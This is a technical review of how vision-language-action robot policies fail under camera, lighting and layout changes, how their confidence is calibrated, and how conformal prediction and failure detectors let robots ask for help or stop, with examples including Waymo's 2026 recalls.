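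The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so just before the grasp it shows the object up close and from a familiar angle, wherever the fixed camera is. Room lighting also affects this close view less. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, lost 50 to 72 points when the lighting changed. The black-frame test probably understates how much the wrist view contributes, because the models were never trained on black images.

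The team also trained OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera, which allows a cleaner comparison. The version with the camera scored 43 points higher under camera changes, 25 points higher under noise and 18 points higher under changed light. It scored 6.5 points lower under changed starting poses, so the second view did not help with unfamiliar paths. The test also made no changes to the wrist camera itself, which is the camera most likely to hit something on a working arm.

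### When two changes occur together

A warehouse rarely changes one thing at a time. Fei and colleagues therefore ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each single change and each pair of changes, leaving out reworded instructions. If two changes do their damage independently, each should leave the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. The expected success rate for the pair is then

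s₁₂ = s₁ · s₂ / s₀,

where s₁ and s₂ are the success rates under each change alone and s₀ is the rate with neither. The team's own statistic is a covariance calculated over the successful attempts, and it is negative exactly when the measured rate falls below this product. With s₀ = 97.1%, four of the fifteen pairs come out as follows.

| Pair of changes | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 50.6 | 37.7 |
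| Background and noise | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Camera and starting pose | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| Light and layout | 60.7 | 57.2 |

All fifteen pairs fell below the expected rate, and twelve of the shortfalls were statistically significant. This is stronger evidence than it may look, because if some tasks were simply easy, they would survive both changes and push the measured rate above the expected one. The largest shortfall involved new backgrounds, which on their own lowered the rate by only about 11 points. A plausible reason is that a policy facing a moved camera relies on familiar landmarks such as the table's edge, and a new texture removes them.

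Whether two changes together do "more harm than expected" depends on how the expected harm is calculated. Adding the losses from camera changes and noise predicts a success rate of 31.7%. The measured rate was 36.7%, so by that method the two did less harm than expected. The multiplicative rule is better here, because addition predicts a success rate below zero for camera and starting pose changes together. The experiment covers only one model, and newer models may respond differently to combined changes.

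### Scores in late 2026

Fei and colleagues built the published benchmark by generating 14,000 altered tasks and removing those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, which left 10,030. Later models score much higher on this set than the original ten models did.

*E0.5* (Lai, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.8% for a model built on a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests MCF-Proto, which expresses movements in a local frame. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reruns another team's model, ABot-M0, with a different language-and-image network. The next table compares these models with π0.5, the successor to π0, and the version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues retrained on altered scenes. The overall score includes results on reworded instructions.

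| Model | Trained on altered scenes? | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, before retraining | No | 55.6 | 21.7 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | Yes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| ABot-M0, rerun | No | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| MCF-Proto | No | 69.7 | 66.0 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 82.1 | about 81 |
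| π0.5 | Not stated | 78.4 | 73.6 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| ΔWAM | Unclear | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 58.4 | 87.8 |
| E0.5 | No | 84.4 | 83.7 | 98.5 | 95.5 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 88.8 |

The 87.8% reported for ΔWAM is doubtful. Its category scores, which include 91.2% for reworded instructions, average about 83% when weighted by the benchmark's official task counts. The same calculation for E0.5 gives its reported 88.8%. *ΔWAM* describes the training data only as "the official demonstrations", which could mean the original recordings or the altered ones.

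Small differences between rows mean little. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Leap-VLA* that published scores on the original LIBERO come from different test protocols and aren't directly comparable. The same caution applies here, since π0.5 scores 84.4% in one paper's table and 85.7% in another's. Reassuringly, the ABot-M0 rerun came within half a percentage point of the 80.5% that other papers list for the original model, although the rerun skipped the usual training on robot recordings.

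Changes to camera view, starting pose and layout are still the hardest, though no longer for every model. ΔWAM handles new starting poses almost perfectly but fails in more than a third of its attempts when the camera moves. E0.5 has no comparable gap, but its three lowest scores are still for these changes. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a companion benchmark for two-armed robots, π0.5 had the highest success rate under camera changes of the six models that *ΔWAM* compares, at 45.6%. ΔWAM's success rate was 19.1%, compared with 92.2% in unchanged scenes.

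### Training on varied scenes

To train the retrained model in the table, Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in scenes with new cameras, lights, textures, noise and extra objects, and kept the attempts that still succeeded, which gave them over 20,000 recordings. After retraining, the success rate rose by 37 points in tests with changed cameras and by 11 points in tests with noise.

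The starting-pose score rose by only 9 points, to 30.3%, because the team built its data by replaying recorded movements. A recorded movement remains correct when the camera moves, but not when the arm starts somewhere else or the target is in a new place, so the data included neither of those changes. Covering them would have required new demonstrations or a planner that generates new movements. The 92.8% for cameras came from test viewpoints that differed from the training viewpoints by only 5°. It shows that a policy can fill in gaps between views it knows, but it is little evidence of how the policy would handle views outside that range.

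The effect of varied data is even starker on RoboTwin, the two-armed benchmark on which RoboTwin 2.0-Plus builds. In the comparison by Lai and colleagues, StarVLA learned from 50 demonstrations per task in clean scenes, then succeeded in 46.5% of clean scenes and 3.2% of randomised ones. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a closely related model trained on both kinds of scene reached 88% on both. The two models also differ in other ways. The extra recordings raised StarVLA-α's success in clean scenes too, from 50.3% to 88.2%, so some of the benefit probably comes from having more data of any kind.

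Altering existing training images requires no new recordings. E0.5's developers trained it only on clean scenes, but they randomly altered the images and blended pairs of them together. It then succeeded in 79.9% of RoboTwin's randomised scenes. A version trained without these alterations, and for half as long, succeeded in 35.0%. In clean scenes, that version's success rate was 86.0%, only 3 points below that of the first, so a test in clean scenes would hardly have revealed the difference.

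### Geometric representations and local frames

The other remedies change the policy itself. E0.5 learns to predict what the depth of each point in the scene and the positions of the cameras will be when the current action chunk ends. The idea is that a policy trained to work out where things are in space should depend less on where they appear in an image.

Lai and colleagues tested the effect of geometry by changing only the prediction task, with image alterations switched off. In RoboTwin's randomised scenes, the model succeeded 20.0% of the time with no geometric task and 19.6% when it reconstructed the present scene. Geometry helped only when the model had to predict the future scene, which raised success to 35.0%. Other designs that use geometry have had mixed results. Spatial Forcing, which trains a VLA model to match the features of a geometric network, scored 56.9% under LIBERO-Plus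 camera changes and 37.9% under changed starting poses, well below π0.5.

MCF-Proto changes the coordinates in which the policy describes a movement. Most policies output movements along fixed axes, so pulling open a drawer that faces north and one that faces east are entirely different outputs. MCF-Proto first predicts a rotation Rₜ, which defines a local set of axes, and then a movement Δx_local along those axes. It converts the result back with

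Δx = Rₜ · Δx_local.

Both drawers can then share one local movement, "pull back", with a different rotation for each.

MCF-Proto beat OpenVLA-OFT with changed cameras (69.7%) and changed starting poses (66.0%), but it is unclear how much the local frame contributed. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of removing individual parts of their design only on the original LIBERO tasks, where the complete version scored 97.7% and a version with a standard output layer scored 93.8%. MCF-Proto also scored 12.5 points above OpenVLA-OFT under changed lighting, which has nothing to do with axes, so something else in the model or its training must have helped. The local frame could also fail when a camera moves, because the policy estimates the rotation from the same images and can choose the wrong axes if the new view misleads it about the scene.

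### Adaptation during use

A robot could also adjust to a moved camera by practising in the new conditions, but none of the models above does this during the tests. The closest is RIPT-VLA, one of the original ten, which starts from OpenVLA-OFT and improves by trial and error in simulation. It scored 58.3% under camera changes and 36.7% under changed starting poses, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT on both. Because it practised before the scenes were changed, these results don't show whether practising in the changed scenes would help.

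This kind of practice is harder outside a simulator. RIPT-VLA learns from a signal that marks each attempt as a success or failure, and the simulator supplies that signal without error. A physical robot would have to judge its own success through the camera that has moved, and mistaking a failure for a success would reinforce the wrong movement. Where the shift is small and known, moving the camera back is safer.

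### Tests on physical robots

Lai and colleagues compared E0.5 with π0.5 on the Zerith H1 humanoid and the two-armed AgileX Piper robot. The robots placed a computer mouse, packed a charger and cleared rubbish, first with familiar objects and then with unfamiliar ones or in new arrangements. Each figure is based on 30 attempts.

| Robot and model | Familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zerith H1, E0.5 | 100.0 | 73.3 |
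| Zerith H1, π0.5 | 76.7 | 46.7 |
| AgileX Piper, E0.5 | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| AgileX Piper, π0.5 | 80.0 | 63.3 |

Changed conditions lowered the success rate of every combination by 17 to 30 points, so the weakness to new layouts seen in simulation also appears on real robots. The ranking of the two models is less certain, because they differ by only one attempt on the Piper under changed conditions. Varied training data helped here too. First training a smaller version of E0.5 on about 160,000 recordings of another robot raised its success rate on the Piper under changed conditions from 53.3% to 73.3%.

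Light and background seem to matter more on physical robots than simulated scores suggest. *ΔWAM* reports tests in which a Tianji arm with a many-jointed hand moved cooking ingredients, and testers scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by how much of the task it completed. π0.5 averaged 0.73 under normal conditions, 0.53 in red light, 0.10 in green light and 0.10 with a new tabletop background. In the LIBERO-Plus simulation, the same kind of model succeeds in about 95% of attempts with new light or backgrounds. The ΔWAM model scored at least 0.60 in every condition with the ingredients, but when it wiped a whiteboard, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.20 with the new background. Each average covers only three attempts, and strongly coloured light is a harsh test, but drops this large make it unsafe to conclude from simulated scores that light and background are solved problems.

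Neither team moved a camera on its physical robots, so these tests do not cover camera movement, the change that does the most damage in simulation. A company installing an arm can test this itself by turning the camera a few degrees at a time, repeating a batch of ordinary jobs after each turn, and noting the angle at which the arm starts to miss.

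## Why planners act on weak evidence

When a robot arm's camera has shifted position, the arm reaches for the wrong spot as smoothly as before. Most policies have no step that makes the robot slow down or choose a different action when the evidence is weak. This kind of overconfident planning has several causes, and all of them can occur in one machine.

### One best guess instead of several

Perception software usually computes probabilities and then discards them. Suppose a forklift's detector rates a shape in the aisle as 55% likely to be loose plastic wrap and 45% likely to be a crouching worker. If the detector passes on only the more likely label, the planner receives "plastic wrap" and drives over the shape. If it passed on both probabilities, even a simple planner could brake. Detection thresholds have the same effect. A detector that reports only objects scoring at least 50% doesn't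 report a cyclist who scores 45%.

Engineers simplify like this because considering every possible scene takes too much computation. Ten objects with three possible labels each make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible scenes, too many for most planners to check several times a second. According to Ma and colleagues, machines therefore often continue under high uncertainty when they should slow down, look again or put off the action. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that estimating uncertainty helps only if the later stages represent it and act on it.

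### Training on finished tasks

Operators who record demonstrations for imitation training seldom include cases where they decide a grasp is too risky, and developers often discard failed attempts. The policy therefore learns what to do next but not when to stop. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) states that imitation does not explicitly teach a model whether its behaviour will succeed.

Learning by trial and error can strengthen the habit of acting on weak evidence. If success earns one point and everything else earns none, attempting a job with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 points on average, while declining it earns nothing, so the policy learns to attempt every job. If failure instead loses one point, the average score for an attempt is p − (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so attempting is better than declining only when p is above 50%.

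Published success rates give developers a similar incentive, because a robot that stops and asks may score no better than one that breaks something. But penalizing failure too heavily produces a robot that refuses every task.

### A movement at every step

OpenVLA, one of the models in the camera tests, describes each movement with seven numbers and divides the range of each into 256 steps. For every step k the network computes a score z_k, then turns the scores into probabilities:

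p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j).

The probabilities of the possible steps always add up to 1, and the model picks the most probable step. If the model had almost no basis for choosing, each step would get about 0.4%, and the arm would still carry out whichever was slightly ahead. No step means "do not act". The model can choose zero movement, but in the recordings that means the operator's hand paused, not that the operator had doubts.

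Confidence can stay high under distribution shift because the same formula compares the possible movements only with one another, without checking whether the image resembles the training images. With two options, scores of 2 and 0 give the first option a probability of 88%, and scores of 6 and 0 give it 99.8%. An unfamiliar tabletop can produce the wider gap.

### Gaps in an instruction

Language models add another cause, because they tend to fill in what a request leaves out. If a worker says "bring me the crate" and there are two, the model may write "lift the grey crate" as the next subtask. The assumption is plausible, but the network that carries out the subtask receives a definite order with no indication that the model guessed.

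A planner can fail in the same way when asked for an object that isn't there. *VL-Calibration* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, sorted confident wrong answers by cause. Most came from misperceiving the image or inferring things it did not contain. In a smaller group, prior expectations overrode the image. A robot planner with either weakness could wrongly identify a blue crate when asked for one that is missing. Fei and colleagues found a similar failure in robot arms that reached for the usual object although the instruction named another.

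### Confidence calibration

Confidence calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For a perfectly calibrated robot,

P(success | stated confidence = c) = c

for every value of c. Of all the jobs for which it states 80%, it completes 80%.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the attempts into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

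ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of attempts in group b and N the total. Suppose a forklift states its confidence before each of 200 jobs.

| Stated confidence | Jobs | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Gap × share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.020 |

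The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11. The forklift is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, and the ECE counts both as errors.

A planner's confidence can have a low ECE without helping anyone tell risky jobs from safe ones. The forklift completed 153 of the 200 jobs, so if its confidence had been 76.5% on every job, its ECE would have been zero. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks failures below successes. A common score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has lower confidence than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

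### When acting costs less than asking

How much a given mismatch matters depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a wrong action costs 50, asking a person costs 1, a correct action costs nothing, and the person's answer always settles the matter. If the planner is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × 50 on average. Acting is cheaper than asking when

(1 − p) × 50 < 1, or p > 0.98.

Suppose the planner reports just over 98% confidence but is right only 85% of the time. It acts, with an average loss of 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, when asking would have meant a loss of 1.

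Underconfidence does much less harm. A planner that is right 99% of the time but reports 90% confidence asks needlessly, for a loss of 1 instead of an expected 0.5. Underconfidence can add at most 1 to the expected loss per decision here, compared with up to 49 for overconfidence. If the loss from a wrong action were only 5, the threshold would fall to 80%, and the planner that is right 85% of the time should act without asking. A robot sorting socks can therefore tolerate a mismatch between confidence and accuracy that would be unacceptable in one carrying glassware, although both have the same ECE.

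### Measurements on VLA models

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the ECE of four VLA models on LIBERO's simulated household tasks. They ran 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set, including compressed versions of OpenVLA. They measured confidence as the average probability of the values the model chose for its first action, before the arm moved. The models had not been trained to make this average match their success rate, so the experiment tested whether it did anyway. The table shows eight of the 22 combinations. LIBERO-10 contains the longer tasks, such as putting two items in a basket.

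| Model | Task set | Success rate (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | Object | 93.6 | 0.046 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 88.0 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 75.8 | 0.151 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97.2 | 0.162 |
| MolmoAct | LIBERO-10 | 77.2 | 0.175 |
| NORA | LIBERO-10 | 67.4 | 0.184 |
| NORA | Object | 96.0 | 0.210 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 53.2 | 0.381 |

Some of these errors reflect underconfidence. Stated confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can contribute no more to the ECE than the failure rate. NORA failed in only 4% of the Object trials, so at least about 0.17 of its 0.210 ECE came from underconfidence. UniVLA's error on the Spatial tasks was also mostly underconfidence.

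OpenVLA was almost certainly overconfident on LIBERO-10, where it had a success rate of 53.2% and an expected calibration error of 0.381. Those figures mean its confidence averaged about 91% if it was consistently too high, or about 15% if it was consistently too low. The lower average is implausible because each confidence score is the average of seven probabilities, and at least one of them was usually close to 100%, so the other six would have to be only about 1% each.

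Confidence was most reliable around the middle of a task. In the six OpenVLA combinations that Zollo and Zemel followed over time, expected calibration error fell sharply until the arm was about halfway through, then levelled off or rose again. The late rise occurs because the probabilities apply only to the choice of the next movement. An arm that has knocked over a wine bottle can still assign a high probability to its next movement, although it has already failed the task. A robot could hover above the bottle and check its confidence mid-task before deciding whether to grasp it. However, the researchers calculated the halfway point from the length of each finished attempt, which a working robot would have to estimate.

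Two simple methods remove some of the error in the confidence estimates, but they don't change what the robot does. Zollo and Zemel had a language model reword each instruction 20 times and averaged the confidence over all the versions, while the arm still followed the original. OpenVLA's ECE on the Spatial tasks fell from 0.088 to 0.053, though MolmoAct's barely changed. Zollo and Zemel also tried Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve relating stated confidence to observed success in a sample of past attempts. Fitting a separate curve for each of the seven numbers that specify a movement lowered the error by up to almost 20% compared with using one curve for all of them.

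### Whether confidence identifies the failures

Recalibrating confidence scores helps little if they are the same for failures and successes. Godwin found this problem in OpenVLA. On 100 held-out starting arrangements of the LIBERO-10 tasks, its confidence ranked failures with an AUROC of 0.449, no better than chance. At best, recalibrating such a score would give every job the overall success rate, 58%, and with the costs above, the robot would then ask every time.

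Godwin retrained the model on pairs of moments from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, each taken about equally far through its attempt. Training penalised the model unless its confidence was at least 0.2 higher in the successful attempt. AUROC rose to 0.739, averaged over three training runs, but the share of tasks completed fell from 58% to 55%. The model's confidence comes from the same probabilities that select its movements, so changing the confidence can also change the movements.

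A separate readout avoids that risk because it leaves the arm's behaviour unchanged. Godwin also trained such a readout, a simple linear formula that predicts failure from the original model's internal values. It reached 0.644, and the test was too small to show that the retrained model was better. For a company whose arm already works well, the readout seems the safer choice.

The experiments by Godwin and by Zollo and Zemel took place in simulation, on tasks similar to those in training, so they probably make the models look better than they are. A correction made on old data can also fail under new conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) set alarm thresholds meant to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the rate, its method returned no threshold because the model could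 not support one. On unfamiliar tasks, the statistical guarantees of both this method and the conformal prediction methods it was compared with no longer strictly applied. A single confidence figure mixes how closely a situation resembles successful demonstrations with how likely the robot is to succeed, and *VLAConf* (2026) separates the two.

### Confidence in vision-language models

Robots that plan in words often use a general vision-language model, whose confidence can be even less informative. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, on 2,000 questions about photographs. The model's confidence averaged 99.9% and never fell below 90%, but only 55.6% of its answers were right, so the ECE was about 0.44. A rule to act only above 98% confidence would have stopped almost nothing. If each wrong answer had led to an action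 with a loss of 50, the average loss per question would have been about 22.

The paper suggests that the short answers explain part of this, because the first likely word takes nearly all the probability. Answering questions about photographs also differs from planning for a robot. Still, the result is a good reason to compare word probabilities with outcomes on the robot's own jobs before using them as a safety threshold.

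### Waymo's June 2026 recall

Overconfidence is harder to establish in the field than in the laboratory. A driverless car that enters a closed lane may have acted on weak evidence, but its sensors or software may have missed the closure, or a planning rule may have given another danger priority. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its software in June and November 2026 over closed freeway lanes.

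The June filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

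The first of those explanations is a planning rule that would send a car between the cones even if the software had identified them with certainty. Waymo left the field for the cause blank and did not report how probable its software had considered a closure. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described the software as failing to recognise closures, but the filing also describes it as having the wrong priorities.

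The update, which all the driverless vehicles had received by 29 June, improved recognition and changed the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a sensible response to weak evidence, but the change does not show that the earlier software's confidence estimates were wrong.

Two other Waymo recalls are easier to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, covers cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed but did not stop. The software had the evidence but responded too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off before it had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. The filing mentions features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles,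 which suggests that a planning rule caused the error.

### The two November recalls

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy and attributed the problem only to "unusual circumstances". That phrase could equally describe missed evidence, misjudged evidence or a planning rule, and the June explanation may not apply. The new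 incidents began three months after the June update, so either that update was not enough or the autumn closures differed from the ones it addressed. Similarly, most of the school-bus violations behind the inquiry the regulator opened in November, which covered nearly 3,000 vehicles, happened after Waymo said its update had fixed the problem.

The second recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The car may have acted on weak evidence, because an officer who is briefly hidden is probably still directing traffic. But a rule that cancels a hand signal after a few seconds would produce the same movement, even if the software assigned a high probability to the officer still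 being there.

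## How a planner can ask, wait or decline to act

When an officer directing traffic disappears behind a van, a self-driving car can wait and look again. A robot can also ask a person or decline the job. All three options require a rule for deciding when the evidence is too weak, and a planner's stated confidence is a poor basis for that rule. Conformal prediction addresses this problem by comparing each new case with past cases whose correct answers are on record.

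### Conformal prediction with 99 past cases

Suppose a forklift's planner lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. Engineers collect 99 past instructions, note what the worker actually meant each time, and score every case:

s = 1 − p(correct option).

A score near 0 means the planner favoured the correct option, and a score near 1 means it almost ruled that option out. For n past cases and an error allowance ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

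k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a 10% allowance, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Say the 90th smallest score is 0.80. The planner then keeps every option that scores 0.80 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 20%.

A worker asks for "the crate". The planner gives the grey crate 55%, the blue crate 30%, a toolbox 10% and everything else 5%. Both crates pass, so the forklift asks which one the worker wants. If the grey crate had received 85%, only it would have passed, and the forklift would have fetched it without asking.

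The 90th score is the right one because the new case adds a 100th score to the list. If the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct option passes. Inaccurate probabilities lead to more questions, but the error rate still stays within the allowance.

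### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that

P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε,

as an average over cases like the past ones. It does not hold separately for each condition. If 80% of jobs happen in daylight and the planner keeps the correct option in 97.5% of them, it can keep it in only 60% of jobs at dusk and still average 90%. The average also runs over all the sets of past cases that the engineers might have collected. With one particular set of 99, the long-run rate typically lands about 3 percentage points above or below 90%.

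Perception drift breaks the guarantee because new cases stop resembling the old ones. As dust builds up on the camera, the planner might give the correct crate a probability of 15% where it used to give 40%. More correct options then fall below the fixed 20% cut-off, and errors exceed the allowance without an alert. If the dust hides the blue crate completely, the planner may never list it. The grey crate then gets nearly all the probability, and the forklift acts without asking. Recording new cases through the dusty camera would restore the guarantee, but someone has to notice the dust first.

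### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which brought conformal prediction to language-based robot planning. A language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probabilities it gives the letters A to E are the scores. Comparing single letters avoids a bias against long sentences, whose total probability shrinks with every word.

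If the planner made independent errors in 10% of steps, only 73% of three-step jobs would be free of them. For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues therefore scored each past job by the lowest probability the planner gave to any correct step, so that the error allowance covers the whole job. They used 400 past cases, and labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step jobs and four hours for longer ones. They also tightened the threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of the sets of cases they might have drawn.

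In one test, a wheeled robot with an arm received ambiguous requests in an office kitchen, such as to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. The target was 85% correct plans. Simple Set, the comparison method, ranks the options by the same probabilities and adds them until their total probability passes a fixed level.

| Method | Correct plans (%) | Completed tasks (%) | Jobs with a question (%) |
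|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 62 | 51 | 0 |
| Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |

KnowNo met its target with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still asked in two-thirds of jobs. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in a warehouse with clearer orders would presumably ask less often. The guarantee doesn't cover failures to carry out a correct plan, because it assumes that the robot can complete any step it chooses. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object, and that people answer faithfully.

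These averages could hide a high error rate when KnowNo acts without help. It acted alone in 33% of jobs, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from those jobs, 39% of its unassisted plans were wrong. That is the worst case, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

Using a weaker model mainly made KnowNo ask for help more often. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the answer letters D and E. With it, 87% of KnowNo's plans were still correct, but KnowNo needed help in 86% of jobs.

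### Failure scores from inside the policy

KnowNo needs a planner that can write out its options, which a typical VLA model does not do. Later researchers have instead used conformal thresholds to predict whether an attempt already under way will fail.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector of the same name that reads a VLA model's internal values just before the model converts them into movements. A network of one or two layers turns these values into a failure score at every step. Its developers trained it on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested it on other tasks. They used successful attempts to set the alarm threshold. If they allow a 10% false-alarm rate, at most 10% of new successful attempts should trigger the alarm, but this guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

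On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the better version of SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative. On a physical Franka arm, no method exceeded 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks. The false alarm rate also exceeded the chosen level on three of five benchmarks, probably because the thresholds were set using familiar tasks. KnowNo has the same weakness, which dust on a camera would expose.

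One remedy is to include changed conditions among the past cases. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, reran policies with added clutter and reworded instructions, then used these attempts to train the detector and set its thresholds. On a physical arm running π0, the F1 score rose from 0.41 with SAFE to 0.54 with the new method. However, a rule that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed. With π0-FAST, the new method scored 0.81, SAFE 0.75 and the same rule 0.77. The new method therefore beat the rule only with π0-FAST, though these scores are averages over nine thresholds and a well-chosen threshold might do better.

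Training labels also cause errors. SAFE is trained with every moment of a failed attempt labelled as a failure, although such attempts usually start normally. According to *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), this makes alarms come too early or too late. In the paper's method, people mark the moment an attempt goes wrong. To save labelling time, they do this only for the attempts the detector is least certain about.

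*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to give an earlier warning. It predicts the internal values that would follow from a movement the policy has proposed, and estimates the risk before the robot moves.

### Disagreement between successive plans

A policy's movements also contain a warning signal. Suppose a policy outputs 50 movements, carries out five and then computes a new chunk. The 45 unused movements cover the same moments as the first 45 of the new chunk, so software can compare them:

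D = (1/45) Σ ‖old movementᵢ − new movementᵢ‖².

A value of D that stays large means the policy keeps changing its plan. Earlier detectors instead sampled many chunks at each step and measured how much they differed, which is slow for a VLA model. In the tests reported in *SAFE*, drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 take 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined this disagreement with the size of the movements. Its detector used only the first quarter of each attempt and reached an average AUROC of 0.74 on unfamiliar simulated tasks, compared with 0.65 for SAFE. It did much worse when the team moved it from a simulated arm to a physical humanoid without retraining. There it was right in 11 of 24 attempts, slightly below the 12 expected from tossing a coin. SAFE was right in 5 and a simpler disagreement measure in 1.

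Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, paired disagreement with a measure of how unusual the policy's internal values are:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Here f is the current set of values, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. The alarm sounds if either measure passes its threshold. The method needs no recordings of failures and adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each computation. The table gives the method's results in percent for two VLA models on five physical tasks.

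| Task | X-VLA: failures detected | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures detected | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52 | 0 | 82 | 14 |
| Drawer | 96 | 7 | 69 | 33 |
| Kitchen | 100 | 14 | 89 | 12 |
| Stack T | 89 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Mixer | 92 | 17 | 33 | 0 |

Part of this spread comes from the thresholds, which the team set from only 20 successful attempts with a 5% allowance. By the rule above, k is ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, so the threshold is the largest of the 20 scores, and a single unusual attempt can raise it so high that most failures fall below it. Each pair of rates also comes from only about 60 attempts.

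None of these detectors has a published warning time in seconds. Their developers measure timing as a share of the attempt, so it is unclear whether a person would have time to step in before the arm hits something.

Measuring disagreement can also miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues note that their method can miss a policy that stops confidently or ignores its instruction, because both the plans and the internal values look normal. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, describes a monitor called Sentinel that addresses this by adding a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress on the task.

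### Gathering evidence before acting

Asking works best when the planner is unsure what a person wants. If a worker requests a crate and two are visible, no camera angle will show which one the worker meant. When the planner is unsure about the scene, a second look may settle the question without interrupting anyone.

Take again the shape in the forklift's aisle, 55% likely to be plastic wrap and 45% likely to be a crouching worker. Suppose the forklift moves its camera, and that the new view identifies either one correctly 95% of the time. If the result is "wrap", the chance of a worker falls to

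(0.45 × 0.05) / (0.45 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.95) ≈ 4%.

That is still far too high to drive on. Another look with the same result lowers it to about 0.2%, but only if the errors in the two views are independent. A lidar reading or a wall camera's view therefore helps more than another picture through the same lens.

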